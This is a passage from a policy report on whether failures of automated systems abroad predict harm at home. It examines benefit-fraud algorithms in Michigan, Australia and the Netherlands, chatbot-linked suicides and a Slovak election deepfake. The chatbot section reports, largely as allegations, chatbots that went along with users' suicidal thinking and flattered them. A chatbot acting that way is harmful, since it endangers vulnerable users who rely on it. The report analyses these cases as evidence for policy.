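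"Unknown" should be one of the possible answers, because agencies can easily mistake it for "the same". Steel uses the term "simple induction" for assuming that a finding carries over unless there is a known reason it would not. Trott points out that this assumption makes a forecast easier to justify the less one knows about the two places.

### Does a fault in a shared model transfer by default?

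Assuming that what happened in one place will happen in another is more justified for software than for most things, because two copies of a model can be identical. An agency can therefore reasonably presume that a fault found abroad is present at home and ask the vendor to show otherwise, especially when a test takes only a few days.

The presumption that a failure will carry over is narrow. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single trial as evidence about a specific configuration of model, task, users and organisation. The presumption also should not extend automatically to a rival's model, because *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that models differed substantially in how often they broke the same safety rules.

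Even an identical copy may fail at a different rate in different surroundings. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) notes that medical models trained in one hospital or region often perform worse in another. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about self-driving cars. One study compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers. That is far better evidence than a count of crashes, but it still applies only to roads, places and conditions like those the cars drove in.

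The opposing view is that harm comes mainly from the setting. Jiao and colleagues assigned a main failure to each of 1,331 incidents involving children. The harms occurred most often alongside misuse, poor governance and failures in deployment, and less often alongside model defects. If that pattern is right, a foreign report that covers only the model leaves out most of what an agency needs to know.

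The finding is tentative. Two researchers coded the incidents from public reports, and their agreement about the type of failure was only moderate (0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0.8 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions). Reporters can also see a missing age check more easily than a flaw inside a model, which may have made the setting look more important than it was.

Other coding decisions could have had the opposite effect. In 2025, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the pupil. The researchers recorded this as a reliability failure. They also noted that nobody had to confirm the alarm before armed officers responded, but they assigned each incident only one main failure, so their counts leave out the missing check.

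The Baltimore case shows how both views can be partly right. Another school with the same detector should expect it to mistake harmless objects for guns, but the consequences depend on how the school responds. If a member of staff checks the picture before anyone acts on the alert, the pupil may lose a few minutes, and the error is a hazard that nobody outside the school hears about. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records wide agreement among researchers that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophe in another.

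The presumption that a failure will carry over applies only to the fault itself, and only when the version, settings and language are the same. It cannot replace a test at home, and when the possible harm is serious, the lack of a test is a poor reason to assume the system is safe.

A harm that depends on the setting can still carry over. In 2023, pupils at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which spread through group chats. Jiao and colleagues classed the main failure as malicious use, so the harm came more from the setting than from a defect in the model. But it required only teenagers with phones, photographs of their classmates and an app that didn't check for consent, and few countries could have assumed their own schools were different.

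## Benefit-fraud algorithms in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands

Between 2013 and 2019, public agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands used software to find people who had claimed too much in benefits. In each place, they wrongly demanded money from at least tens of thousands of people. The agencies worked under different laws, used different software and had no known vendor in common. These cases therefore test whether a harm can recur through a shared way of running a public service, without shared technology. Although Michigan is a US state, it can serve as the source country.

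### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million system, to look for false claims. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly everyone who investigated fraud, according to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026). By August 2015, the agency had accused more than 40,000 people of fraud and demanded up to four times what it had paid them, plus interest.

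One cause was that MiDAS spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over its weeks. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other nine. MiDAS would count $400 for each of the 13 weeks, so nine truthful reports of earning nothing would look false. MiDAS also worked from incomplete records, partly because the agency had failed to transfer its old data accurately.

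The people accused had little chance to object. When MiDAS found a mismatch, it posted questions to the person's online account and allowed ten days for an answer. It searched up to six years back, so many of these people no longer used their accounts, and the agency didn't write or phone to tell them about the questions. Failing to answer counted as fraud, and no employee reviewed the result. Most people learned of the accusation only after the 30 days for an appeal had passed.

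A 2016 audit checked more than 22,000 of the accusations and found that 93% were wrong. The agency's early figures had made MiDAS look like a success. Suspected fraud rose fivefold in a year, and the penalties the state collected rose from $3 million to $69 million a year. Michigan stopped the automatic accusations in 2015, after a class action, press coverage and federal pressure. In 2017 it passed a law requiring a person to take part in fraud decisions.

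### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed its own scheme, which became known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the software divided a person's yearly earnings from tax records by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show that their report was right. Anyone who could not do so received a demand for repayment.

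This is nearly the same mistake as Michigan's, and probably a worse one, because people are more likely to change jobs or stop working within a year than within a quarter. Neither system appears to have used machine learning, so someone monitoring only machine learning would have missed both scandals. *Error 404*, an article about tax enforcement in the journal eucrim, lists Robodebt among the failures of predictive models, but Robodebt's central step was a division by 26.

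A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015, and the department started a pilot later that year. Between November 2016 and March 2017, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week and the scheme affected at least 200,000 people, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* to a Senate inquiry.

Moynihan's *Robodebt* describes a web page where clicking "Next" counted as admitting the debt. The scheme also treated a failure to reply as confirmation that its calculation was right, which made its accuracy hard to judge from official figures. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the minister responsible said that 20% of recipients could explain the mismatch, and critics took this as the error rate. But the 20% left out everyone still trying to prove a mistake and, presumably, people who had lost their old payslips.

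The department paused the scheme in January 2017 and resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, found in April that it complied with the law. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, concluded that parts of the averaging were unlawful, and the government stopped using averaging two months later. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

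### The Dutch childcare scandal and SyRI

The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, introduced automated fraud detection in 2013. A summary from the University of Antwerp describes two tools, both of which it classes as machine learning. One searched parents' paperwork for mistakes as small as a missing signature, and was very good at finding them. A single mistake could stop a family's benefit and lead to a demand that the family repay everything it had received, because Dutch law did not let officials reduce the demand in proportion to the mistake. These demands averaged between €27,500 and €30,000, and their size ruined families.

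The other tool gave each parent a risk score based on past fraud cases, and officials used the scores to choose which parents to audit. The Dutch data protection authority tested it with two invented parents who were identical except that one was not Dutch, and the non-Dutch parent got the higher score. Officials had helped create this bias. When they suspected about 100 parents of Ghanaian origin in connection with one childcare provider, they investigated all 6,047 parents of Ghanaian origin in the country, and the tool kept learning from decisions like this.

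The harm began before either tool was introduced. Heikkilä (2022), writing for Politico, describes a student who was told in 2012 to repay benefits going back to 2008. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* notes that the authority often made mistaken demands in the late 2000s, and that it introduced the risk score after the government increased its budget on condition that it reduce fraud. The public learned of the self-learning algorithm only in 2019. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Estimates of the number of parents affected range from 30,000 to 40,000.

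*Error 404* reports that the Dutch predictions were wrong in 94% of cases, close to Michigan's 93%. Gilman describes the 94% as the share of cases in which the government could not show wrongful intent. If that is what it measures, many of the parents may have made real but innocent mistakes on a form, and the figure is a poor measure of how well the software read their paperwork.

SyRI, a separate Dutch system, pooled records from the tax authority, benefit agencies, the police and other bodies, and flagged people for investigation. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it was unlawful. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the legislation let agencies use almost any personal data, and that the government kept the risk model secret even from the court. The judges also saw a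 risk of discrimination, since agencies had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. Gilman counts SyRI as partly machine learning. The court found no sign that SyRI actually used "deep learning", though the legislation would have allowed it.

SyRI produced a list of people to investigate and did not send demands for money. Its breach of privacy counts as a harm under the OECD's definition, but it differs from the harm in Michigan.

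### What recurred and what did not

| | Michigan | Australia | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | A mismatch is fraud | A mismatch is a debt | A mistake on a form may be fraud |
| Main fault | Averaging of quarterly earnings | Averaging of yearly earnings | Huge penalties for small mistakes, and higher risk scores for foreigners |
| What the claimant had to do | Answer within ten days on an account many no longer used | Prove past earnings, mostly online | Prove innocence without seeing the evidence |
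| Human review before the demand | None until August 2015 | None | None, for parents with high risk scores |
| Software | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | At least partly machine learning |

Averaging earnings is the closest match among the cases. The agencies in Michigan and Australia both made this error and left claimants to correct it. A monitor who had predicted after Michigan that averaging earnings would produce false accusations would have been clearly right about Australia.

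That warning would have missed the Dutch scandal. A broader description covers it: the agency treats a mismatch or mistake as wrongdoing unless the claimant can disprove it, and no employee checks first. This description is still specific enough to exclude some countries, unlike a forecast that robotaxis will block traffic somewhere. New Zealand, for example, matches similar data but has people check the results.

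Discrimination by nationality was central to the Dutch scandal, but the accounts of MiDAS and Robodebt describe nothing like it. A Dutch official who knew everything about the Michigan case would have had no particular reason to test for such discrimination.

### Could anyone have warned the next government?

| Failure becomes public | Position of the next government | Time left to change course |
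|---|---|---|
| Michigan, July 2015: the *Detroit Metro Times* reports on the accusations | Australia has approved Robodebt but is not yet sending letters in bulk | 16 months, until November 2016 |
| Michigan, 2016: the audit finds 93% of accusations wrong | Australia is expanding the scheme, then pauses it in January 2017 | Until it resumes the scheme after April 2017 |
| Australia, December 2016: the Australian Council of Social Service asks the government to suspend Robodebt | The Netherlands has both the childcare system and SyRI | About three years before the SyRI ruling |
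| Netherlands, January 2021: the cabinet resigns | Many other EU tax authorities already use risk-scoring tools | No launch to postpone, but they can still add checks |

The newspaper report came three months too late for Australia's Cabinet. An earlier warning was possible, because legal aid offices in Michigan were inundated with calls soon after the launch, and by 2014 appeal judges were openly criticising the agency's evidence. To get that warning, a foreign monitor would have had to phone one of those offices or read the judges' decisions.

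Australia's mass letters began 37 months after Michigan launched its system. Michigan's failure took 21 months to reach the newspaper, which left 16 months to verify the report and respond before the harm became widespread, far longer than in the invented phone-line case.

It is less certain that a monitor could have identified the fault in 2015. Gilman's account of the averaging comes from a 2019 court ruling, and outsiders may not have known about the averaging in 2015. But the lack of human review and the practice of treating silence as guilt affected everyone who called the legal aid offices. A warning about those two practices would have been specific enough to act on, and a good monitor would also have asked the claimants' lawyers where the mismatches came from.

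Australia could then have tested for the fault without harming anyone. It had been matching tax and benefit records since the early 1990s, and officers used to check each mismatch with the person's employer, according to the New Zealand news outlet BusinessDesk. The department could have applied averaging to a sample of those old cases and counted how often the result was wrong.

None of these accounts mentions Australian officials studying Michigan, though that is weak evidence that nobody did. By January 2018, IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* had noted that Australia introduced "a similar approach in 2016 with similar results". Australia continued for almost two more years.

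Australian officials had warnings at home and hardly needed Michigan's example to know that something was wrong. In November 2014, before the Cabinet decision, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that the averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. Compliance staff at the Department of Human Services raised concerns in early 2016, but their managers dismissed the concerns.

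Some officials also hid what they knew. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people. The Royal Commission had earlier found that the proposal put to Cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

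A foreign warning sent only to the department would therefore probably have achieved little. It could have been more useful to the Ombudsman, because the department had no power to withhold Michigan's audit. The audit found that 93% of similar accusations were wrong, which would have given the Ombudsman good reason to demand Australia's error rate before letting the scheme resume.

The first prominent international warning came in October 2019, too late for Australia, where the government gave up averaging a month later. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, Alston (2019) told the United Nations about Robodebt, SyRI and faulty benefit systems in Britain and Ontario. The Ontario system used an IBM product that welfare programmes in Australia, Germany, New Zealand and the United States also used. A monitor who tracked only shared products would have followed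 the IBM product and missed the link between Michigan and Australia.

### What the courts could stop

Lawsuits helped to end MiDAS and Robodebt, but only after the agencies had accused very large numbers of people. Individual appeals did much less to stop them. Australian tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A claimant who won could escape the debt, but the department kept sending the same letter to other people. Compensation took even longer, and one Michigan class action did not produce a $20 million settlement until 2024.

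Dutch courts at first supported the harsh demands that parents repay childcare benefits, and the country's highest administrative court ruled several times that officials were right not to reduce them. The courts then read the law as requiring this harm, whereas in Australia the averaging broke existing law and a legal challenge could stop it. A home country that relies on its courts as a safeguard should check whether its own law would forbid such harm or require it.

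Privacy law let six organisations challenge SyRI's legislation under the European Convention on Human Rights without waiting for the system to produce thousands of false accusations. Claimants in Michigan and Australia had no equivalent case to rely on. Alston, who submitted a brief to the Dutch court, said the ruling set "a strong legal precedent for other courts to follow" (Scoop, *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts*, 2020).

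Hopes for the Dutch court's SyRI ruling were probably too high. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius find that its immediate effects were limited, because the court judged only the legislation in front of it. The Dutch government soon proposed a new law, nicknamed "Super-SyRI", that would let agencies and private companies analyse even more data, though the government also promised a public register of its algorithms. In 2024 a parliamentary inquiry into the childcare scandal warned that it could happen again (DutchNews, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024).

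The harm may also have recurred in Michigan, despite the state's own experience of it. In 2017 the state settled a lawsuit by agreeing to have a person review every fraud allegation. Claimants have since sued again, alleging that the agency broke the agreement and is still wrongly freezing benefits and seeking repayment. The case was continuing in 2025, so these allegations remain unresolved.

Access to evidence may affect which challenges succeed. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) tabulates 30 cases about government benefits. In the Robodebt, Dutch childcare benefits and MiDAS cases, challengers gained full access to the evidence and won a remedy. In Indiana, which borders Michigan, challengers to an automated welfare system gained no access and lost in 2012, the year before MiDAS began. There are exceptions. In 2021, for example, California reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment system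 although challengers had no access. But if a lawsuit fails and the evidence stays secret, the next government to consider a similar system also loses its best chance to learn from that evidence.

### France, Germany and New Zealand

In *Lessons to Be Learned from the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal*, Hadwick and Lan (2021) set out what the scandal implied for protecting taxpayers' rights, then compared the French and German tax authorities' algorithms to see whether either country had learned from it. They published within a year of the Dutch cabinet's resignation, so neither country had had much time to change its laws.

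Later evidence suggests that few European governments had done so. The University of Antwerp's summary, which draws on Hadwick and Lan's study, reports weak safeguards and shrinking tax offices across the EU, and warns against treating the scandal as purely Dutch. *Error 404*, written while the EU was still drafting its AI Act, counts at least 70 AI systems in the tax authorities of 18 EU countries. Most of these systems help enforce tax rules, and most EU tax authorities that use them have no specific legal basis or safeguards for them. It also warns that the draft Act could leave many of the systems outside its rules for high-risk AI. These findings show that the conditions for a similar scandal exist, but neither publication reports one in France or Germany.

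New Zealand matches tax and benefit records much as Australia does. BusinessDesk reports that case managers control the process there, and that the government has not tried to automate the pursuit of old debts on a large scale. It had a similar incentive to automate, since people owed the Ministry of Social Development NZ$1.53 billion in June 2018, about half of it from overpayments. Data matching alone therefore does not seem to cause the harm, and having a person check each mismatch may prevent it.

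This is one columnist's description, and no audit has confirmed that New Zealand's debts are accurate. It is also not evidence that a warning worked, because New Zealand seems to have kept the older method that Australia abandoned, and would probably have avoided a scheme like Robodebt even if nobody there had heard of it.

The Michigan, Australian and Dutch cases also cannot show how often such failures recur, because all three are famous for having failed. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider set of public systems, but it also selects them by outcome, because it studies systems that governments had cancelled. To estimate a rate, someone would have to list the benefit-fraud systems in use in a given year and follow all of them, including those that never made the news.

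### Newer systems

Governments have continued to automate fraud detection, increasingly with machine learning. Denmark's benefits agency reportedly had about 60 AI and machine-learning models to detect fraud by 2019. In the United States, according to Gilman, the Department of Government Efficiency, created under the second Trump administration, alleged widespread fraud in federal programmes, dismissed workers and replaced them with AI. Michigan had also cut its investigators when it automated their work.

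Gilman cites an official estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion from American unemployment insurance during the pandemic, much of it through organised identity theft. Governments facing losses on that scale are unlikely to heed a warning that only tells them not to automate, but they may be more willing to have an employee check each case before demanding money.

Some legislators have at least heard about the earlier failures. Testimony to a Maryland legislative committee in 2025 included Heikkilä's article on the Dutch scandal and IEEE Spectrum's article on MiDAS.

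The averaging error may also recur in Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Moynihan points out that proposals to make people report their work to keep their coverage rest on the same assumption of steady income as Robodebt. Before anyone lost their insurance, a state could test the planned rules on past records of seasonal and casual workers and count how many eligible people the rules would remove.

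## Chatbots and suicide from Belgium to the United States

On 28 March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot. Over the next two years or so, at least three American teenagers died by suicide after using chatbots, and their families sued the companies. Governments had no part in spreading these products, which anyone with a phone could download. It is not obvious how much anyone could have learned from the Belgian report at the time, even though it looks like a clear warning now.

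### The death in Belgium

La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) calls the man Pierre. He worked as a health researcher, had two young children, and had become intensely anxious about climate change. The chatbot, Eliza, ran on Chai, an app for talking to AI characters. Reporters who read the conversations found that Eliza went along with almost all of Pierre's reasoning and never contradicted him. When he shared suicidal thoughts, it did not try to dissuade him.

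Pierre's widow was convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot, and a psychiatrist who had occasionally seen him agreed. But Pierre had also gone through a crisis about a year before he found the app. His wife had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no need for treatment.

The Flemish broadcaster VRT had known about the case for weeks and decided not to interview the widow. One of its journalists explains why in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* (Verheyden, 2023). VRT had asked whether Pierre had earlier psychological problems or took medication that could affect his behaviour, but the family's intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive. Verheyden concluded that a direct link was hard to prove, and that the published excerpts showed at most that the chatbot had not stopped him.

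The fault in the software was easier to confirm. The Belgian newspaper De Standaard tried the same technology and found that it could encourage suicide, according to a report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 505*. In Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), Chai's founders said they had worked around the clock to add a crisis message. Vice's reporters then tested the app and could still get dangerous answers by asking directly. The founders also said they had trained the underlying open-source model to be more emotional and engaging, which suggests that the product's design was at least partly the cause.

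Mathieu Michel, Belgium's secretary of state for digitalisation, called the death "a serious precedent" and set up a working group to propose changes to the EU's draft AI Act, according to La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023). Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI expert who had put the family in touch with the newspaper, wanted the EU to move chatbots into a higher risk category. In Lovens's interview *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (2023), De Ketelaere also asked what would happen if children or teenagers came across a chatbot like Pierre's.

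### Italy's order against Replika

On 2 February 2023, 54 days before La Libre's report, Italy's data protection authority cited the danger to minors when it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. Luka responded by blocking the app there.

Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) sets out the authority's reasons. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but not an age. It did not block users who said they were minors, and press tests had shown that it gave children wholly unsuitable replies. Luka advertised it as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety, which the authority thought could increase the risk to vulnerable people.

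The Italian order does not mention suicide or self-harm. It gave an earlier warning about who was at risk and which safeguard was missing, but not about the failure that La Libre described. An American official who read only the order might have asked companies about age checks without thinking to test how their chatbots responded to suicidal thoughts.

In June 2023 the authority agreed to suspend the ban if Luka met several conditions, according to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). These included an age check at registration and a waiting period so that minors couldn't immediately try again with a different birth date. Luka said it had complied, but Garante privacy's *AI* (2025) reports that the authority still found the age checks deficient in several respects when it announced a €5 million fine in May 2025. An appeal was pending at the time.

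### Three deaths in the United States

| Death | Age and state | Chatbot | Time since La Libre's report | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 13, Colorado | Character.AI | 7 months | 2025 |
| February 2024 (Sewell Setzer III) | 14, Florida | Character.AI | 11 months | October 2024 |
| April 2025 (Adam Raine) | 16, California | ChatGPT | 2 years | August 2025 |

The three cases involved systems similar to Chai, the one in the Belgian case, but none involved Chai itself. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes the complaint by Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, and dates his first use of Character.AI to April 2023, within weeks of La Libre's report. He later told a Character.AI chatbot that he was having suicidal thoughts. The chatbot asked whether he was considering suicide, but then replied in a way that appeared to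 normalise or even encourage the idea. Setzer had a therapist, but his mother learned of his relationship with the chatbot only after he died.

The public learned of Setzer's death eight months later, through the lawsuit. The Colorado death happened before Setzer's but became widely known after it, so anyone in 2024 calculating the lead time from the Belgian case would have got 11 months instead of seven.

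### What is alleged and what is established

Garcia sued Character.AI's developer and Google, which had invested heavily in the developer, for wrongful death and other claims. Google said it had never had a role in designing or managing the company's AI. In May 2025 a federal judge let the main claims proceed and declined to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but did not decide what had caused Setzer's death. That question will not go to trial, because Character.AI has since settled with the families suing over injuries to minors, as it confirmed to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism for *Social media on steroids* (2026).

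The cases against OpenAI are still open. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reported in July that the suit by Raine's parents was heading for a jury. By December, a San Francisco court was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

Some of the plaintiffs live outside the United States. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued in an American court over her daughter's death (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Habib had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. This is one side's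 account, but if it is right, the case for blaming the chatbot is stronger than it was in Belgium.

Eight state attorneys general also filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The main accusation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. A state may be able to win on that point without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The states also object to sycophancy, the tendency of some chatbots to agree with and flatter their users, which closely resembles the fault that La Libre found in Eliza.

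Most of the facts established so far concern the software. Journalists reproduced the fault in Chai, and OpenAI has acknowledged moments when its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". The claims that chatbots caused these deaths, and that the companies knew of the danger, remain allegations. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled that a chatbot caused a user's suicide.

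Counting deaths among users can't show whether a chatbot contributes to suicide. Chai said it had 5 million users in March 2023. At the worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 450 of them would die by suicide each year even if the app were harmless, or about 50 in any six weeks. A death after six weeks of use is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the case against the app depends mostly on what the chatbot wrote. But if the app raised the risk by a tenth, it would cause 45 more deaths a year, and nobody could tell from the total which deaths it had caused.

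An agency that relies on databases could easily mistake an allegation for a finding. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Encouraged Suicides, Leading to Harm and Legal Action*. Its machine-written explanation treats the harm as having already occurred and the chatbots as its direct cause, but the underlying news was that families had filed lawsuits.

### Users in crisis, and the response

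OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of crisis in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts two of these estimates into numbers of people, based on a total of 800 million weekly users. The last figure below uses the same total.

| Sign in conversations, October 2025 | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
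|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers should not be added. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still relied on the October 2025 data in September 2026. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use the following month, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026).

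These figures show how often a bad reply could matter, which is the exposure figure missing from the Belgian report. They measure distress among users, much of which would exist without ChatGPT, so they can't show how many people the chatbot helped or harmed.

OpenAI also estimated that its updates had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. In a separate test on difficult conversations, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from its new model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were acceptable, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

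OpenAI has added other safeguards. In September 2025 it began sending some conversations showing acute distress to models that follow safety rules more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). In May 2026 it let adults name a trusted person whom it may alert if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm (OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026)). Character.AI introduced a separate model for under-18s and a notice after an hour of use.

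Outside tests of the protections for teenagers have been discouraging. Chakarian describes a report that found ChatGPT's safeguards had failed to alert parents. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 after the lawsuits had begun, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. If the state publishes those counts, foreign agencies will have a source other than the companies' own announcements.

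### What American authorities could have learned in 2023

News of the Belgian case reached the United States within days, when Vice covered it, and by 29 April it had appeared in The Markup's *In AI We (Don't) Trust* (2023). An American official could have learned that a companion chatbot had gone along with a user's suicidal thinking, that the app was already available outside Belgium, and that journalists could reproduce the fault.

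That was enough to justify a test. Adult testers could have held the same scripted conversations with Chai, Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT, some over several weeks, and recorded how each chatbot responded when the user mentioned suicide. They could have repeated the test while posing as teenagers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could also have asked the companies for their own test results. It did order seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots, but not until September 2025, nearly two and a half years after La Libre's report.

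Officials could not have used the Belgian case to estimate how many Americans would come to harm. It involved one adult, the cause of death was disputed, and it gave no rate of harm. The case would have been poor grounds for banning companion chatbots, but testing them requires much less justification.

Nobody can know whether testing in April 2023 would have prevented any of the three deaths. Chai's hurried fix was incomplete, and Replika's age checks were still deficient after two years of pressure from a regulator with the power to block the app. Officials would also have had to read past the headlines. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* names the wrong product in its title, although the article correctly identifies the model as GPT-J. Anyone who relied on the title would have warned about ChatGPT by mistake, even though that warning would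 have seemed far-sighted in 2025.

### Matching warnings to outcomes in hindsight

A sceptic could object that any later harm can be matched to some earlier report. The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan showed how easily someone can adjust the description of a failure to make two events match. Here the warning is also chosen afterwards from many reports. In early 2023 journalists were reporting that Microsoft's Bing chatbot said it wanted to be alive, that Replika sexually harassed users, and that a mental health charity had tried a chatbot on people seeking counselling.

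With enough warnings, at least one will almost certainly resemble a later harm by chance. If there were 40 warnings, each with an independent 5% chance of such a match, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. The Belgian report's resemblance to the American deaths is therefore weak evidence that foreign reports predict harm at home until someone has also counted the warnings that matched no later harm.

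De Ketelaere's interview is a small example, because quoting only the question about teenagers makes it look more prophetic than it was. De Ketelaere also suspected that developers were manipulating users by inserting human-written dialogue into chatbots, and the American lawsuits described above do not rest on any similar claim.

A fair test would start with a complete list of comparable warnings from a fixed period, such as January to April 2023. The AI Incident Database could supply part of the list, since it has entries for both Chai and Italy's Replika order. People shown only the 2023 texts would then predict a specific American outcome for each warning, with a deadline. A separate group that had not seen the warnings would list the chatbot harms that came to light in the United States by that deadline. Comparing the lists would fill in the two-by-two table of hits, misses and false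 alarms.

The list might begin like this:

| Warning from early 2023 | American outcome to look for by April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Replika gives minors sexual content and does not check ages | Minors receive sexual content from a companion chatbot |
| Chai's chatbot goes along with suicidal thinking | A user dies by suicide after a chatbot does the same |
| Replika users suffer crises after the company restricts the chatbot | Users need urgent care after a company changes a companion chatbot |
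| Bing's chatbot tells a user that his marriage is unhappy | A user leaves a partner at a chatbot's urging |
| Developers manipulate users through inserted dialogue | An investigation finds a developer doing so |

Garcia's complaint alleges the first two outcomes. Checking for the others requires a proper search, and nobody appears to have published one. The testers would also have to set a minimum number of cases, because with hundreds of millions of users, almost any outcome will occur in at least one case.

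They would also need to decide what counts as proof. The Belgian warning came true within a year if a detailed complaint with chat records is enough, but it has not yet come true if a court must first find that the chatbot caused the death.

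## Warnings that did not carry over

A fair count of foreign warnings includes those that were not followed by similar harm at home. Sometimes the original report was mistaken. In other cases the failure was real but did no damage, perhaps because few people used the system or because somebody fixed it in time. An agency needs to know why the harm did not occur, because a real failure can still cause harm later.

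### The fake recording in Slovakia

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with a journalist about rigging the vote. The conversation never happened, but tens of thousands of people heard the recording, according to Kőváry Sólymos's *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (2023). Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine.

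Commentators soon used the case to predict what would come next. *The Times* asked whether this was the first election swung by deepfakes, and the technology journalist Casey Newton wrote that the same would "likely soon occur in many more countries". In November 2023, Levine and Savoia applied the lesson to the United States in *Slovakia's election deepfakes show how AI could be a danger*.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, doubt that the recording decided the election. People suspected it had because Šimečka led in the exit polls and then lost. But many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and were unwilling to answer them, so the polls probably understated his support all along.

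The recording also benefited from unusual local conditions. It appeared during the 48 hours when Slovak media and politicians had to stay silent about the election, which made it hard to debunk widely. Schneier adds in *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* that Meta's rules on manipulated media covered faked video but not faked audio. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, more than half believed false stories about election manipulation, and prominent politicians shared the recording. A fake about vote-rigging might have much less effect in a country where people trust the count and journalists can respond to it within the hour.

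### The elections of 2024

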